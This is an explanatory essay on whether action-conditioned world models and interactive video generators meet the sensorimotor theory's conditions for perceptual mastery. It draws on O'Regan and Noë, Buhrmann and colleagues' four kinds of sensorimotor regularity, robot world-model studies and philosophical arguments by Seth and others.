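# Action-conditioned world models and interactive video generators as candidate sensorimotor systems

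## Predicting what is seen next, with and without actions

An action-conditioned world model is a machine-learning system that predicts what a camera or other sensor will register next, given what it has registered so far and an action, such as turning the camera or pressing a key. Engineers use these models to let robots and game-playing programs rehearse actions without real trials. Google's Dreamer is an early example. Some of these models are interactive video generators, which produce pictures fast enough for a person to steer through them. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) describes a current one, which Google has opened to subscribers.

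A passive video model predicts later frames from earlier frames alone, with no input for how the camera moved. This matters for a theory of perception from psychology and philosophy, on which seeing is knowing in practice how one's sensations change as one moves. A passive model has no movements of its own to relate to the frames it receives, whereas an action-conditioned model at least takes movements as input.

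### The sensorimotor theory of vision

In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) argue that seeing is a way of exploring one's surroundings, and that it rests on knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies. They oppose the familiar view that the brain builds an internal representation of the scene and that activity in this representation gives rise to seeing. They object that this view leaves the main thing unexplained, which is why activity in an inner representation should come with an experience at all.

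A sensorimotor contingency is a lawful dependence of sensory input on movement. Most examples are so ordinary that people overlook them. *Précis of Action in Perception* (Noë, 2006) points out that objects loom larger as we approach them. Sounds also grow louder as we near their source. When we move our head to the left, everything in view moves to the right (Pak, 2025, *Sensorimotor Contingencies*).

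To show why such laws might matter to a brain, O'Regan and Noë imagine engineers steering an underwater vessel by remote control. A sea monster has scrambled the cables, so the screens and dials no longer make sense and the levers no longer do what they did. The engineers can recover by pressing buttons and watching what changes on the panel. According to the theory, the brain is in a similar position. Nothing in a nerve signal itself marks it as visual or auditory, but signals from the eyes and ears change with movement in different ways.

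Some contingencies depend on the sensory apparatus. When the eye rotates, the image on the retina shifts and distorts depending on the size of the rotation, the curvature of the retina and the optics of the eye. Moving forward makes the image flow outwards, and blinking makes it go blank. Blinking does not affect sounds, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other. Other contingencies depend on the object being looked at. When a pitcher turns, its handle disappears behind its body, which does not happen with a bottle because it has no handle.

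A straight line illustrates both kinds. Suppose the eye rests on the midpoint of a long horizontal line, whose image forms an arc across the back of the eyeball. If the eye turns to a point above the line, the image falls on a different arc, which would look curved on a flattened-out retina. That distortion comes from the apparatus. But if the eye moves along the line, and the line is infinitely long, the same receptors receive the same stimulation before and after. This invariance comes from the line, because a straight line matches itself when it slides along its own length, and it would hold even if the optics were terrible or the optic nerve scrambled. A perceiver could therefore detect straightness from how input varies with movement, whatever code the brain uses for the input.

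O'Regan and Noë hold that, to see, an animal must be exploring its environment in a way that both kinds of contingency govern, and the animal or its brain must be attuned to those contingencies. They call this attunement mastery. It is practical knowledge, like knowing how to ride a bicycle, and people who have it generally cannot state the laws involved.

Their main illustration is a missile guidance system that tracks an enemy aircraft through a camera. If the missile turns left, the image of the target shifts to the right, and if the missile slows down, the image shrinks in a predictable way. A working system adjusts to these changes as it steers, and in that sense has mastery of the contingencies of aircraft tracking. When the system is out of order, the camera may still register the same images, but the system no longer uses them properly. Later theorists have found more than one kind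 of regularity in the example.

They add that mastery makes sense only relative to a system's behaviour and purpose in its usual setting, which matters a good deal for artificial systems. If the same guidance system were installed as a fairground ride, it might need to lunge and brake in ways that would ruin a missile, and mastery would then involve a different set of laws. They even allow that the broken system has a kind of ineffectual mastery. To tell what a system has mastered, one therefore has to know what it is doing and for what purpose, as well as how its mechanism works.

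Visual awareness requires more than this. A driver deep in conversation responds to the road and the traffic without noticing that the car ahead is red. O'Regan and Noë compare this driver to an automatic pilot. The driver becomes aware of the colour by thinking about it, mentioning it or letting it influence a decision. Awareness requires the perceiver to use its exercise of mastery in thought and planning, and they say explicitly that this applies to machines too. They also hold that awareness comes in degrees, so that a machine is aware to the extent that it plans and behaves rationally, and they rated the machines of 2001 low by that measure.

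Critics objected that people can see while paralysed or lying still. O'Regan and Noë replied that experience requires knowledge of how movements would affect sensory stimulation, not action itself, and that a paralysed person can have this knowledge provided that they once had some control over their visual input. Knowing what a movement would do to the next image is close to what a predictive model computes. But when the philosopher Ned Block observed that the contingencies for a nearly blind and paralysed person would be simple enough to program into a laptop, O'Regan and Noë answered that programming them in would not give the laptop practical mastery. They found it hard to see how a machine without a body could have any. They were willing to grant perceptual experience to a robot that had a body, mastered the contingencies and used this mastery to engage with the world in a thoughtful,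 adaptable way. An action-conditioned predictor falls somewhere between the laptop and the robot.

The best-known evidence for the theory comes from distorting spectacles. Noë describes a subject who wore prism lenses in experiments from around 1950. The light reaching the subject's eyes was still in good focus, but head movements no longer had their usual effects on the image. Walls seemed to slant, a truck seemed to bend, and the road seemed to arch like a wave. Wearers who actively explored their surroundings later adapted. Noë treats the initial confusion as a partial blindness caused by a loss of sensorimotor knowledge, not by a defect of sensation. The case is good evidence that spatial vision depends on a learned relation between movement and stimulation. It is weaker support for the larger claim that seeing consists in knowing such relations, since the subject could still recognise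 trucks and trees, and Noë accepts that colour and brightness were unaffected.

### Two prediction problems

The contrast between passive and action-conditioned models can be put in two expressions. A passive video model estimates

p(next frame | past frames),

the probability of each possible next frame given the frames so far. An action-conditioned predictor estimates

p(next frame | past frames, actions),

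where the actions include the one taken now. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives formal definitions of both and locates the difference in the current action. A model that receives a record of past actions but not the present one still counts as unconditioned.

Probability theory ties the two together:

p(next frame | past frames) = Σ p(action | past frames) × p(next frame | past frames, action),

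with the sum running over every action that might come next. Zhu makes the same point in words: an unconditioned predictor implicitly averages over the behaviour in its data.

Suppose a camera has been standing still in front of a desk, with a lamp in the middle of the picture. In footage like this, the camera stays put half of the time, turns left three times in ten and turns right twice in ten, and each turn shifts the lamp 100 pixels the opposite way. Training that penalises squared error in each pixel pushes a passive model towards a blend of the three outcomes, with the lamp at half strength in the middle and fainter copies on either side. If the model must instead output a single position for the lamp, the position that minimises expected squared error is ten pixels to the right of centre, where the lamp never is. A model that samples from the possible outcomes produces a sharp picture,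 and in three samples out of ten it shows the result of a left turn. But this is a guess about what the camera operator will do. An action-conditioned predictor that is given "left" as an input doesn't have to guess, and puts the lamp 100 pixels to the right.

The sum also shows that a passive model mixes two kinds of knowledge. One factor, p(action | past frames), describes the habits of whoever held the camera. The other describes what a given movement does to the picture, which is much nearer to a sensorimotor contingency. If the footage came instead from a security camera that only sweeps left, the passive prediction would change completely, but the action-conditioned one would stay the same, provided that the operators never turned for reasons not visible in the frames. A passive model's sharp samples may show exactly how a room looks as a camera turns, but the model has no way to link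 that change to a movement of the camera rather than to the room sliding sideways past a motionless one.

*Motion Prediction Under Multimodality with Conditional Stochastic Networks* (2017) reports that every model given only one frame failed on footage from moving cameras, because the next frame depends on the camera's motion, which a single frame does not reveal. On footage from a fixed camera, one frame was enough for plausible predictions. Several frames help because a camera that is already panning will probably keep panning. A passive model should therefore be at the greatest disadvantage when the movement is about to change.

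An action input removes only the uncertainty that comes from the movement. The camera's forward motion, for example, does not determine how far away each surface is or what a passer-by will do. *Geometry-Based Next Frame Prediction from Monocular Video* (2016) reports that three earlier models, given the camera's own motion as an action, still produced fuzzy frames, especially when the background was moving. It attributes the fuzziness to training on pixel colours, which leads a network to predict a weighted average of the possible outcomes.

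In *How You Move Tells What You'll Do*, Jun, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict from a player's head-mounted camera whether a basketball shot would go in. On 74 shots kept out of training, the model was right 56.8% of the time from the images alone, which is near chance, and 93.2% of the time when it was also given the true path of the player's head over the following moments. That path is not available in advance, so they also had the system predict it from the view before the shot, which gave 81.1%. Movement is thus partly predictable from what has already been seen. The sample is small, however, and part of the improvement came from information the movement carried about the shot, rather than from knowledge of the movement's effects. The head turned left for shots that missed to the left, for example, but turning one's head does not make a ball miss.

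### Predictor, policy and world

The term "world model" does not always refer to an action-conditioned predictor. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, reports that the definition is unsettled. The chipmaker NVIDIA defines world models as models that can learn an environment's dynamics and generate video, while other groups also require action-conditioning. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) uses the stricter definition, at least for robots, and excludes models that only generate plausible video. According to *World Models* (2026), a broader survey, the action input allows a model to address questions such as what would have happened after a left turn instead of a right one. The same dispute applies to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which the company described as a world simulator. In Live Science's *'World models' are the future of AI, but how do they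 work?*, the computer scientist Yunzhu Li rejects the label because Sora's training videos had no action labels, so the model cannot predict what would have happened under a different action.

Even on the strict usage, three roles are easy to confuse. The predictor estimates what will follow from an action. The policy chooses the action, given what the agent has observed and, usually, a task. The world then produces the actual result, which may differ from the prediction. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, the paper that made the term common, built a car-racing agent that shows these roles clearly. One network compressed each frame into a short code. A second network, the predictor, estimated the next code from the current code, the action and a memory of what came before. A separate controller, the policy, had only 867 adjustable numbers and used the code and the predictor's memory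 to set the steering, accelerator and brake. The racing game was the world, and returned the next frame.

The predictor can also stand in for the world. Ha and Schmidhuber ran the controller inside the predictor, treating each predicted code as if it were a real observation. An interactive video generator works in the same way, with a human choosing the actions. The user is the one who explores and finds that the scene shifts right as the view turns left, while the generator produces the regularities that the user relies on.

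This makes O'Regan and Noë's conditions harder to apply than the presence of an action input might suggest. Their missile combines a camera, a way of choosing movements and a sky to fly through. A predictor could at most account for the missile's attunement to sensorimotor contingencies, while exploration also needs a policy and an environment that responds to its actions. If mastery is relative to behaviour and purpose, it is not obvious that a predictor by itself has any relevant behaviour, unless predicting counts.

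### Who chooses the actions

A predictor receives actions during training and again in use, and the two sets may come from different sources. In training, it usually learns from recordings. Zhu assumes data from one or more "behavior policies", such as people demonstrating a task or operating a robot remotely. According to Live Science, the vast majority of world models learn from prepared data of this sort rather than from their own interaction. In use, the actions may come from a person, a script or a policy that uses the predictor. In Ha and Schmidhuber's racing agent, the predictor learned from 10,000 runs of random actions. The trained controller then supplied the actions during races, and in a web demonstration, visitors could override the controller and steer the car through the predicted scenes themselves.

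Control engineers call a loop open when actions are set from outside and closed when they depend on what the system has just sensed. With recorded data, whether the loop is open or closed depends on which system is meant. A human driver steers by what is visible on the road, so the loop was closed for the driver. It is open for a predictor later trained on the recording, because nothing the predictor computed affected where the car went. The engineers with the scrambled cables could press whichever button they were unsure about, but a predictor that learns from recordings can only use the actions that other people chose.

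Whether this matters is partly an empirical question, and animal research gives a reason to suspect it does. Pak cites the experiments of Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised kittens in pairs. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other in a small gondola, so both received much the same visual stimulation. Only the walking kitten later responded normally to an apparent drop. The carried kitten resembles a passive video model fairly well. It is less like an action-conditioned predictor, which receives a record of another agent's actions along with the images. Held and Hein had no way to give a kitten such a record, so their experiments don't show whether it would supply what passive video models lack if someone else always chooses the actions.

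## Four kinds of sensorimotor regularity and which one a predictor learns

O'Regan and Noë use the term "sensorimotor contingency" both for the way an image shifts when the eye turns and for the regularities a missile must be attuned to as it chases a target. The image shifts the same way whatever made the eye turn, but the missile's path depends on how the missile responds to its camera input. *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies* (Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran, 2013) identifies this ambiguity throughout the literature and replaces the single term with four. The four definitions are exact enough to show which kind of regularity an action-conditioned predictor learns.

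Most published examples of sensorimotor regularities describe the immediate effect of an arbitrary movement, but a few do not. In one experiment, people wore a single light sensor on the hand, and a device vibrated whenever the sensor detected a lamp. They could judge the lamp's distance only by swinging the arm in an arc that kept the sensor pointed at the lamp, so that the elbow and shoulder angles changed together. The regularity that revealed the distance existed only while they kept up this movement.

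### Opening and closing the loop

Buhrmann and colleagues describe an agent and its surroundings by five quantities: the state of the environment (e), the position and posture of the body (p), the sensor readings (s), the agent's internal state, such as its neural activity (a), and the motor command (m). Angulo and Acevedo-Valle, in *On Dynamical Systems for Sensorimotor Contingencies*, write out the equations that couple them. With the letters of the 2013 paper, and a dot for the rate of change, they are:

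- ė = E(e, p): the environment changes by itself and in response to the body.
- ṡ = S(e, a): the sensors respond to the environment and to the agent's internal state.
- ȧ = A(a, s): the internal state develops under the influence of the sensors.
- ṁ = M(a): the internal state drives the motor command.
- ṗ = B(m, e): the motor command and the environment move the body.

The moving body then changes what reaches the sensors, which closes the loop.

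Deleting the fourth equation opens the loop again. The motor command becomes a free variable that an experimenter could set to any value, and the remaining equations relate movement to sensation. In simple cases this relation has the form s = g(m), with the body's position as a background condition. Buhrmann and colleagues call it the sensorimotor environment. It covers the sensory result of every possible motor command and depends only on the surroundings and the body. Two animals with the same body in the same place share a sensorimotor environment even if one is exploring and the other is asleep.

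Their main example is a sponge held between thumb and forefinger. Its sensorimotor environment includes the facts that closing the grip further takes more effort and raises the pressure on the skin, and that the pressure vanishes once the fingertips are further apart than the sponge is wide.

Putting the fourth equation back gives the sensorimotor habitat, the set of paths that an agent can follow when its own responses drive its movements. The habitat also depends on the agent's internal state. For example, someone might tend to squeeze a sponge until it resists by a certain amount, let go until the pressure has almost gone, and squeeze again. That rhythm is part of the habitat, but nobody could work it out from the sponge and the hand alone, since another person might press once and hold. Buhrmann and colleagues compare the sensorimotor environment to a room, whose walls limit what a person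 can do there without determining whether the person meditates, lies down or exercises. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* illustrates the point with model robots that form self-maintaining habits. Robots with a visual sense formed different habits from robots with an auditory one, so the contingencies limited which habits could arise, but each sense still allowed several.

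A sensorimotor coordination is a pattern within the habitat that reliably helps the agent do something, so it also depends on a task. If the person wants to tell soft sponges from hard ones, the squeezing rhythm becomes a coordination, because the distance the fingers travel before they meet the set resistance indicates softness. Squeezing by a fixed distance and noting the pressure would also work. Lightly stroking the surface would not help with this task, even if the strokes were regular.

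A sensorimotor strategy, finally, is a way of organising coordinations that the agent uses because it does better by some norm, such as speed or accuracy. A worker with thousands of sponges to sort may squeeze each one once, while someone who cares more about accuracy squeezes several times. A strategy therefore depends on a norm as well as on everything the other three kinds depend on.

These terms resolve a puzzle in the missile example. O'Regan and Noë credited a broken guidance system with a kind of ineffectual mastery, which Buhrmann and colleagues find close to paradoxical. Buhrmann and colleagues say instead that the working missile shows sensorimotor coordinations. The broken one may still fly along stable paths, but these aren't coordinations because they don't help it track aircraft. If the fault has left the camera and steering intact, both missiles have the same sensorimotor environment,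 so someone with complete knowledge of that environment couldn't use it to tell which missile was broken.

### An agent that tells wide shapes from narrow ones

To test the definitions, Buhrmann and colleagues built a simple simulated agent. It moves left or right along a circular track that holds two bell-shaped bumps, one narrow and one wide, and a single sensor measures how close the surface directly in front of it is. They liken this to a blind person exploring shapes with a cane. Their appendix gives the track a length of 1 unit and the bumps widths of 0.03 and 0.08. The bumps' height changes between trials but is always the same for both, so the agent can't tell them apart by height. The controller has two simulated neurons. One receives the sensor reading's rate of change, and the other sets the agent's velocity. An evolutionary algorithm tuned the network by favouring agents that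 spent the last two seconds of each ten-second trial near the narrow peak.

The best agent approached both bumps at the same constant speed. When it reached the narrow bump, it began to swing back and forth, moved slowly towards the peak and settled close to it with smaller swings. It moved away from the wide bump.

Buhrmann and colleagues then plotted the sensorimotor environment, which here is the change in the sensor reading for every position and velocity. The two bumps produced surfaces of similar shape, though the wide bump's was flatter. Both surfaces were symmetrical, because the bumps are symmetrical and the agent can move equally well in either direction. The researchers predicted from this symmetry that an agent with its left and right reversed would still tell the bumps apart but would scan the opposite side of the peak, and a test confirmed this. But the surfaces don't explain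 why the agent stays at one bump and leaves the other, since an agent with the opposite preference would face the same surfaces.

For any constant input, the network settled on a velocity of about 0.6 in one direction or about 0.2 in the other. In a middle range of inputs it could settle on either, depending on its recent state. Since it never settled on standing still, the agent could stay near a peak only by alternating between the two velocities. The approach to the narrow bump carried the agent far enough to switch the network from one velocity to the other and start a cycle, but the approach to the wide bump did not, and the agent drifted off. The agent distinguishes the bumps without anything like a predictor, and Buhrmann and colleagues stress that nothing in the network represents the sensorimotor environment.

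Conversely, a model can capture a sensor's whole sensorimotor environment without containing any information about which steps an agent will take. Suppose a sensor at distance x from the centre of a bump reads exp(−x²/2w²), where w is the bump's width. A step from x = 1 to x = 0.5 raises the reading by about 0.276 when w = 1, from 0.607 to 0.882, but by only about 0.087 when w = 2, from 0.882 to 0.969. A model captures this sensor's whole sensorimotor environment if it gives the correct change for every position, step and width.

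Suppose two agents start at x = 1 and move towards the centre of a bump in steps of 0.5. The first turns round whenever the reading falls, so it ends up pacing back and forth across the centre of either bump. The second turns round whenever a step raises the reading by more than 0.2, so it leaves the narrow bump after one step but walks straight over the wide one. Only the second agent distinguishes the bumps by its behaviour, although the same model predicts every reading that either agent will get if it is given the steps.

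A single change in the reading also doesn't determine the width. On the narrow bump, a step of 0.5 towards the centre from about x = 0.43 raises the reading by 0.087, the same as the step from x = 1 on the wide bump. An agent that doesn't know where it is must therefore combine several readings. A predictor must do the same, which is one reason to give it past observations along with the current action.

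### Where the action input fits

A predictor's action input plays the same role as the motor command once the equation ṁ = M(a) is removed. The user can set it to any available value, and the predictor contains no rule for choosing one. The predicted frame corresponds to the sensor reading s. The prediction also depends on the position of the body and the state of the surroundings, since moving forward makes a nearby wall look much larger but hardly changes the view of a distant mountain. Neither is an input, so this information has to come from the past frames. With past frames in their place, the predictor estimates s = g(m) for the current situation. Running it with every action in every situation would approximate the sensorimotor environment.

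Buhrmann and colleagues propose to study g by changing the motor command slightly while holding everything else constant. Angulo and Acevedo-Valle object that the body's pose cannot be held constant, because the command changes it and the environment then affects it in turn. This is less of a problem for a frame-by-frame predictor, since each new frame provides new evidence about the pose. But in an imagined rollout, the predictor receives its own output instead of new observations, so its evidence about the pose is only as accurate as its earlier predictions.

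Pak describes a simplified mathematical version of the theory that treats the agent's sensory state as a list of numbers and each action as a matrix, a table of numbers that turns one sensory state into the next. Physical law determines how each matrix transforms the state, while the order in which the agent applies the matrices makes up its habits. An action-conditioned predictor learns a more flexible counterpart of the matrices, and a policy chooses the order of actions. Pak's version assumes that only the agent's actions change what it senses. A video predictor cannot assume this, because cars and people move whether or not the camera does.

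A passive video model learns the sensory side of the camera operator's habitat, because the operator's M(a) is mixed into its predictions. Adding an action input gives the model more information and also changes the target of learning from a habitat to a sensorimotor environment.

How much of perception this captures depends on one's theory. James Gibson's ecological psychology holds that perceivers pick up properties that stay constant as they move, whatever causes the movement. On that view, the sensorimotor environment contains all the structure perception needs, and a good enough predictor would have learned all of it. Buhrmann and colleagues reply that some regularities, like the rhythm of squeezing, exist only because of how the agent responds. They ask why people squeeze sponges and stroke tables rather than the reverse. An account that treats action as a free variable cannot answer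 this, and neither can a predictor, which takes its actions as given. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns against reducing perception to passively monitoring contingencies.

### Learning from one player's habits

The argument so far assumes that training shows the predictor what every action does. But recordings usually come from agents with habits, and *OpenWAM* (2026) notes that demonstrations contain only the actions and outcomes that the demonstrator selected. Such recordings sample a single habitat, which may reveal little of the wider sensorimotor environment.

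Suppose all recordings of the narrow bump come from a player who always steps towards the centre. From x = 1, every recorded step of 0.5 raises the reading by 0.276. A predictor that ignores its action input and outputs 0.276 at this point fits the recordings perfectly. It would also predict a rise of 0.276 for a step outwards, but the reading would fall by 0.282.

In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested trained models for this failure by keeping the state the same, replacing the recorded action with others and measuring how much the model's output changed. In one task, Push-T, an agent pushes a block to a target position, and an expert who is far from the block nearly always heads towards it. The model responded less to changes of action in regions where the expert's behaviour was this consistent, and the same happened in three other tasks. This is what one would expect from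 a model that has partly learned the expert's habits in place of the action's effects, although, as they point out, a weak response to the action does not prove that a prediction is wrong.

The models were also tested on new goals that combined familiar states and actions in unfamiliar ways. A model trained on Push-T did poorly on Avoid-T, where the agent has to keep clear of the block, although this requires only ordinary movement in a plane. The image input was part of the problem. When predictors received true positions instead of images, planning still worked on Avoid-T and the other tasks involving only free movement. On tasks involving contact with objects, even these predictors got worse, and their errors often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand.

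Nam and colleagues' explanation is that a free movement has much the same effect wherever the other objects are, so a model can reuse what it has learned in new combinations. The effect of a push, however, depends on exactly how the agent and the object meet. A predictor can therefore generalize beyond the region its player visited if the effect it predicts depends on only a few things and the player has covered the range of each. Turning a camera on the spot is a favourable case because the shift of the image does not depend on how far away anything is, although the scenery that comes into view depends on where the camera is.

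In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained six video models of robot arms on expert demonstrations, then tested them on expert action sequences and on others that an expert would not have chosen. They also ran each sequence in a simulator, so they could compare the gripper's movement in the generated video with its simulated movement. In all six models, the error in the gripper's path was 0.010 to 0.035 metres larger on the non-expert actions, on a measure that combines position and rotation. The share of visibly faulty videos rose by 3.45 to 7.15 percentage points. Other videos looked plausible but showed the wrong movement, which is harder to notice. Training on a wider range of actions reduced one model's average path error over all the test actions from 0.055 to 0.029 metres, and another's from 0.027 to 0.021.

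Models of text-based environments behave similarly. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that training on a mixture of agents makes such models more robust than training on a single expert. By contrast, *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) describes a video model that produces convincing video for action sequences absent from its final round of training, and concludes that the model has learned how commands move the robot. Its evidence is example videos, not measured errors. The paper also credits the result to an earlier round of training on other data, so the result fits the view that breadth of experience is what matters.

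Recordings of a very skilled player may even be less useful than those of a slightly less polished one. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) found in *Beyond Validation Loss* that a robot policy's average success can hold steady or rise late in training while the number of starting situations from which it ever succeeds shrinks. In two tasks, they trained one critic, a network that scores possible actions, on attempts by an earlier version of the policy and another on attempts by the final version. The first critic ranked alternative actions correctly slightly more often, 58.9% against 54.7% in one task and 53.4% against 52.1% in the other. These differences are small and concern critics, not predictors, but they are consistent with less polished recordings being more useful. A predictor that learns from one player's recordings should approximate the sensorimotor environment best along the paths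 that player took, and less well further away.

### Adding a policy, a task and a standard

A policy supplies the equation the predictor lacks. In Ha and Schmidhuber's racing agent, the controller played the role of M(a). Once the controller drives in the game, the paths the car can follow form a habitat. A script that replays a fixed list of key presses would not produce a habitat, because what the car senses doesn't affect what the script does next.

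When a controller practises inside a predictor, its imagined rollouts also form a habitat, but in predicted surroundings. This habitat matches the real one only if the predictor is right about the effects of the actions the controller chooses. As the controller improves, it may choose actions the original player never tried, for which the predictor is least reliable.

A coordination also requires a task. If a racing policy earns reward for finishing quickly, reliably braking when a bend fills the view is a coordination, while habitually weaving from side to side on the straight is only part of the habitat unless it helps the policy finish faster. Even the agent with two neurons has a coordination, which shows that neither a habitat nor a coordination requires a predictor. A predictor can help to train or guide a policy, as it does in some agents that plan with one, but the policy, the world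 and the task turn a sensorimotor environment into the other kinds of regularity.

Strategies are more contentious because they involve a norm. Buhrmann and colleagues leave the norm's origin open, and suggest that an experimenter could impose one from outside by changing the fitness function that guides the agent's evolution. A reward signal also imposes a norm from outside, so by this definition a policy has a strategy if it can take a bend in several ways and regularly uses the one that earns the most reward.

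Di Paolo, Barandiaran and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to perceive in the sensorimotor approach*, argue that an agent that is to keep acquiring new skills as people do must also evaluate its own performance by norms that arise from its own organisation. Their model comes from Jean Piaget's work on infants. A baby that has learned to breastfeed has organised sucking, swallowing and breathing into a cycle in which each stage leads to the next. When the baby first tries a bottle, the cycle may break down, and the breakdown drives the baby to adjust. A score that a programmer has written into a game does not arise from the agent's own organisation. But Di Paolo and colleagues also allow for strategies with external norms that the organism then makes its own, such as efficiency at work. The disagreement is therefore about whether training a policy on a reward makes the norm the policy's own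 or only makes its behaviour conform.

### Whether a key press is a motor command

All of this assumes that the predictor's action input is a motor command. Buhrmann and colleagues take motor commands to be the outgoing signals closest to the muscles or other effectors, and in their account the sensorimotor environment depends on the body that these signals move. The action input to many video predictors is a key press or an instruction to turn a camera, and these predictors have no body.

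However, an agent needs little to meet the formal definitions. Buhrmann and colleagues treat the boundary between agent and environment as a convention that must be kept once it is drawn. The body of their simulated agent is a single number, its position on the track, and its motor command is a velocity. A virtual camera with a position, a direction and a maximum speed has at least as much of a body. Pak also applies the theory to both simulated and physical agents, and says that the same laws hold for any agent that senses the same information and moves in a similar way. By this standard, "turn left" is a motor command for the virtual camera.

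Not every input to a video generator qualifies. A command that makes it rain changes the environment directly, without moving the body, so it falls outside the definition even if the user types it on the same keyboard that controls movement. Two games have different sensorimotor environments if "up" makes a character walk in one and a plane dive in the other. A predictor trained on both must infer from the frames which environment applies.

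The keyboard also plays a different role for its user, whose own motor commands go to the fingers. The keyboard and the virtual camera extend what the fingers can do. People can learn to perceive through such an arrangement. Di Paolo and colleagues describe devices that turn a camera's image into a pattern of vibrations on the skin. Within days, people who controlled the camera themselves began to perceive their surroundings in a way that resembled vision, while people who were only shown things through it did not learn to perceive anything new.

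Key presses also leave out most of what a body contributes to perception. Perceiving the softness of a sponge involves pressure on the skin, the felt position of the fingers and the effort of squeezing, and none of these appears in a video. Predictors that take whole-body human movements as action input capture more of the body's motor contribution, but they still output only what a camera would see. A keyboard-driven predictor can learn a sensorimotor environment, but only that of a camera with a handful of possible movements.

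## Philosophical arguments over whether prediction amounts to perceptual skill

Suppose a predictor has learned a sensorimotor environment perfectly, so that it produces the right next frame for any view and key press, but it never chooses a key press itself. Whether it has mastery depends on what O'Regan and Noë meant by practical knowledge, which they left open enough for later writers to develop in very different directions. Some hold that a suitable predictive model is enough. Others add that the system must use the model to guide what it does or perceives. Enactive philosophers, who explain the mind through an organism's interactions with its surroundings, look for the skill in those interactions and doubt that it requires a model. Some researchers also require the system to have needs or goals of its own.

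### Having the model

The neuroscientist Anil Seth set out the view most favourable to treating prediction as perceptual skill in *A predictive processing theory of sensorimotor contingencies* (2014). He builds on predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by guessing the causes of its sensory signals and revising the guess when the signals don't match. Seth adds that the brain also models how the signals would change under many possible actions, "even if those actions are not performed". Someone looking at a tomato, for example, predicts what they would see if they walked round it. Seth calls a model with many such predictions counterfactually rich, and he proposes that this richness determines perceptual presence, the way an ordinary object looks real. In synaesthesia, a printed letter may come with an experience of colour that does not seem to belong to the world. Seth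 attributes this to the brain having few predictions about how the colour would change with movement.

Applied to predictors, the argument is:

1. Mastery consists in having a model of how sensory input would change under a range of possible actions.
2. A system can have such a model without performing any of the actions itself.
3. An accurate action-conditioned predictor is such a model.

The predictor therefore has mastery, no matter who supplies the actions. On this view, an action input provides the separate predictions that passive video models lack, one for each possible movement, including those the camera operator does not make.

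The claim that a system need not perform any actions goes slightly beyond what Seth claims. A brain may well predict the results of movements it does not make, but the brains his theory was meant to explain belong to animals that do move. The models in his theory are also constantly active in perception, whereas a predictor calculates the result of a left turn only when someone enters "left". Until then, what it has learned about left turns is stored only in the network's connection strengths. This second difference may not matter much, since a brain presumably doesn't calculate the result of every possible movement at every moment either.

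The link between richness and presence is less secure. Moving one's eyes across a cloudless sky changes almost nothing in view, yet the sky looks perfectly real. One reply is that presence depends on richness relative to what people expect of that kind of thing, and they expect little variation from a blue sky. A predictor with four keys has a far smaller repertoire than a person, but if presence depends on relative richness, the predictor may have all the richness its virtual camera allows.

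Even so, Seth would probably not say that the predictor sees anything. His *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) argues that computation may not be enough for consciousness. A simulation is guaranteed to reproduce a process only if computation is sufficient for that process; a simulated rainstorm, for example, doesn't make anything wet. Seth thinks it more likely that consciousness depends on being alive, though he does not claim to have disproved that the right computations would produce it. He therefore considers conscious AI unlikely on current trajectories, but more plausible if AI becomes more like brains or living things. Kleiner's *Defining Biological Naturalism* responds that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems, in which case a machine could have them too.

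Seth treats intelligence, unlike experience, as largely a matter of what a system does, so a sufficiently accurate simulation of it may count as the real thing. Computers do play a version of chess, for example. If mastery is a competence of this kind, Seth can grant it to a predictor and still deny that the predictor has visual experience. But this position weakens his 2014 theory, which used counterfactual richness to explain presence, a feature of experience. If a rich model can exist without any experience, richness can at most explain why some things look more real than others to a being that already has experiences.

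### Using the model

Laflaquière, Hemion and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Perception*, propose a stricter condition for robots. A robot perceives if it uses predictions of what its actions would do to choose among them, and merely reacts if its sensory input directly determines its movements. By this definition, a predictor that never chooses actions does not perceive. It may still have mastered a contingency, because they define that as knowing how a movement transforms the sensory input.

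The same definition counts against Buhrmann and colleagues' two-neuron agent, because Laflaquière and colleagues class robots with evolved neural networks as reacting. They therefore treat prediction as necessary but not sufficient for perception, while many enactive philosophers consider it unnecessary.

Their simulations show that the learning itself depends little on choice. In one, a motor turns a sensor that measures the distance to a wall, and the wall sometimes moves. The agent turns the sensor at random and records each combination of motor position and reading. An algorithm sorts the records into 430 groups, measures how often each group follows each other group, and looks for families of groups that mostly lead to one another. With 15 possible wall positions, it found a family for each, although it could not place some ambiguous readings reliably. The agent can treat a jump between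 families as a change in the world, since no motor command causes one. The method works only if the wall moves less often than the agent does. In another simulation, an agent with a 10-by-10-pixel camera learned how each of eight camera movements shifts an image across the sensor.

The agents in these simulations always moved at random, so they never used their predictions to choose anything. By the researchers' own definitions, the agents had mastered some contingencies but were not yet perceiving. Laflaquière and colleagues note that an agent can learn such models under any policy that produces the relevant movements. If another agent with the same body had made the random movements and recorded the results, the algorithm would have learned the same model. On this view, the predictor lacks a use for its knowledge.

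Hemion (2016), in *Discovering Latent States for Model Learning*, reads the sensorimotor theory more strictly, as claiming that an agent perceives only the contingencies it can influence through its own actions and that other recurring patterns mean nothing to it. A predictor that never chooses actions has no influence over anything it receives. It receives the action as another outside signal, which an engineer could replace with any other informative signal, such as a caption describing the next frame, without changing the training method. The signal counts as an action only because of its role in a larger system. If a robot used the same predictor to choose its movements, the predictor would become part of a system that perceives, even though nothing inside the predictor had changed.

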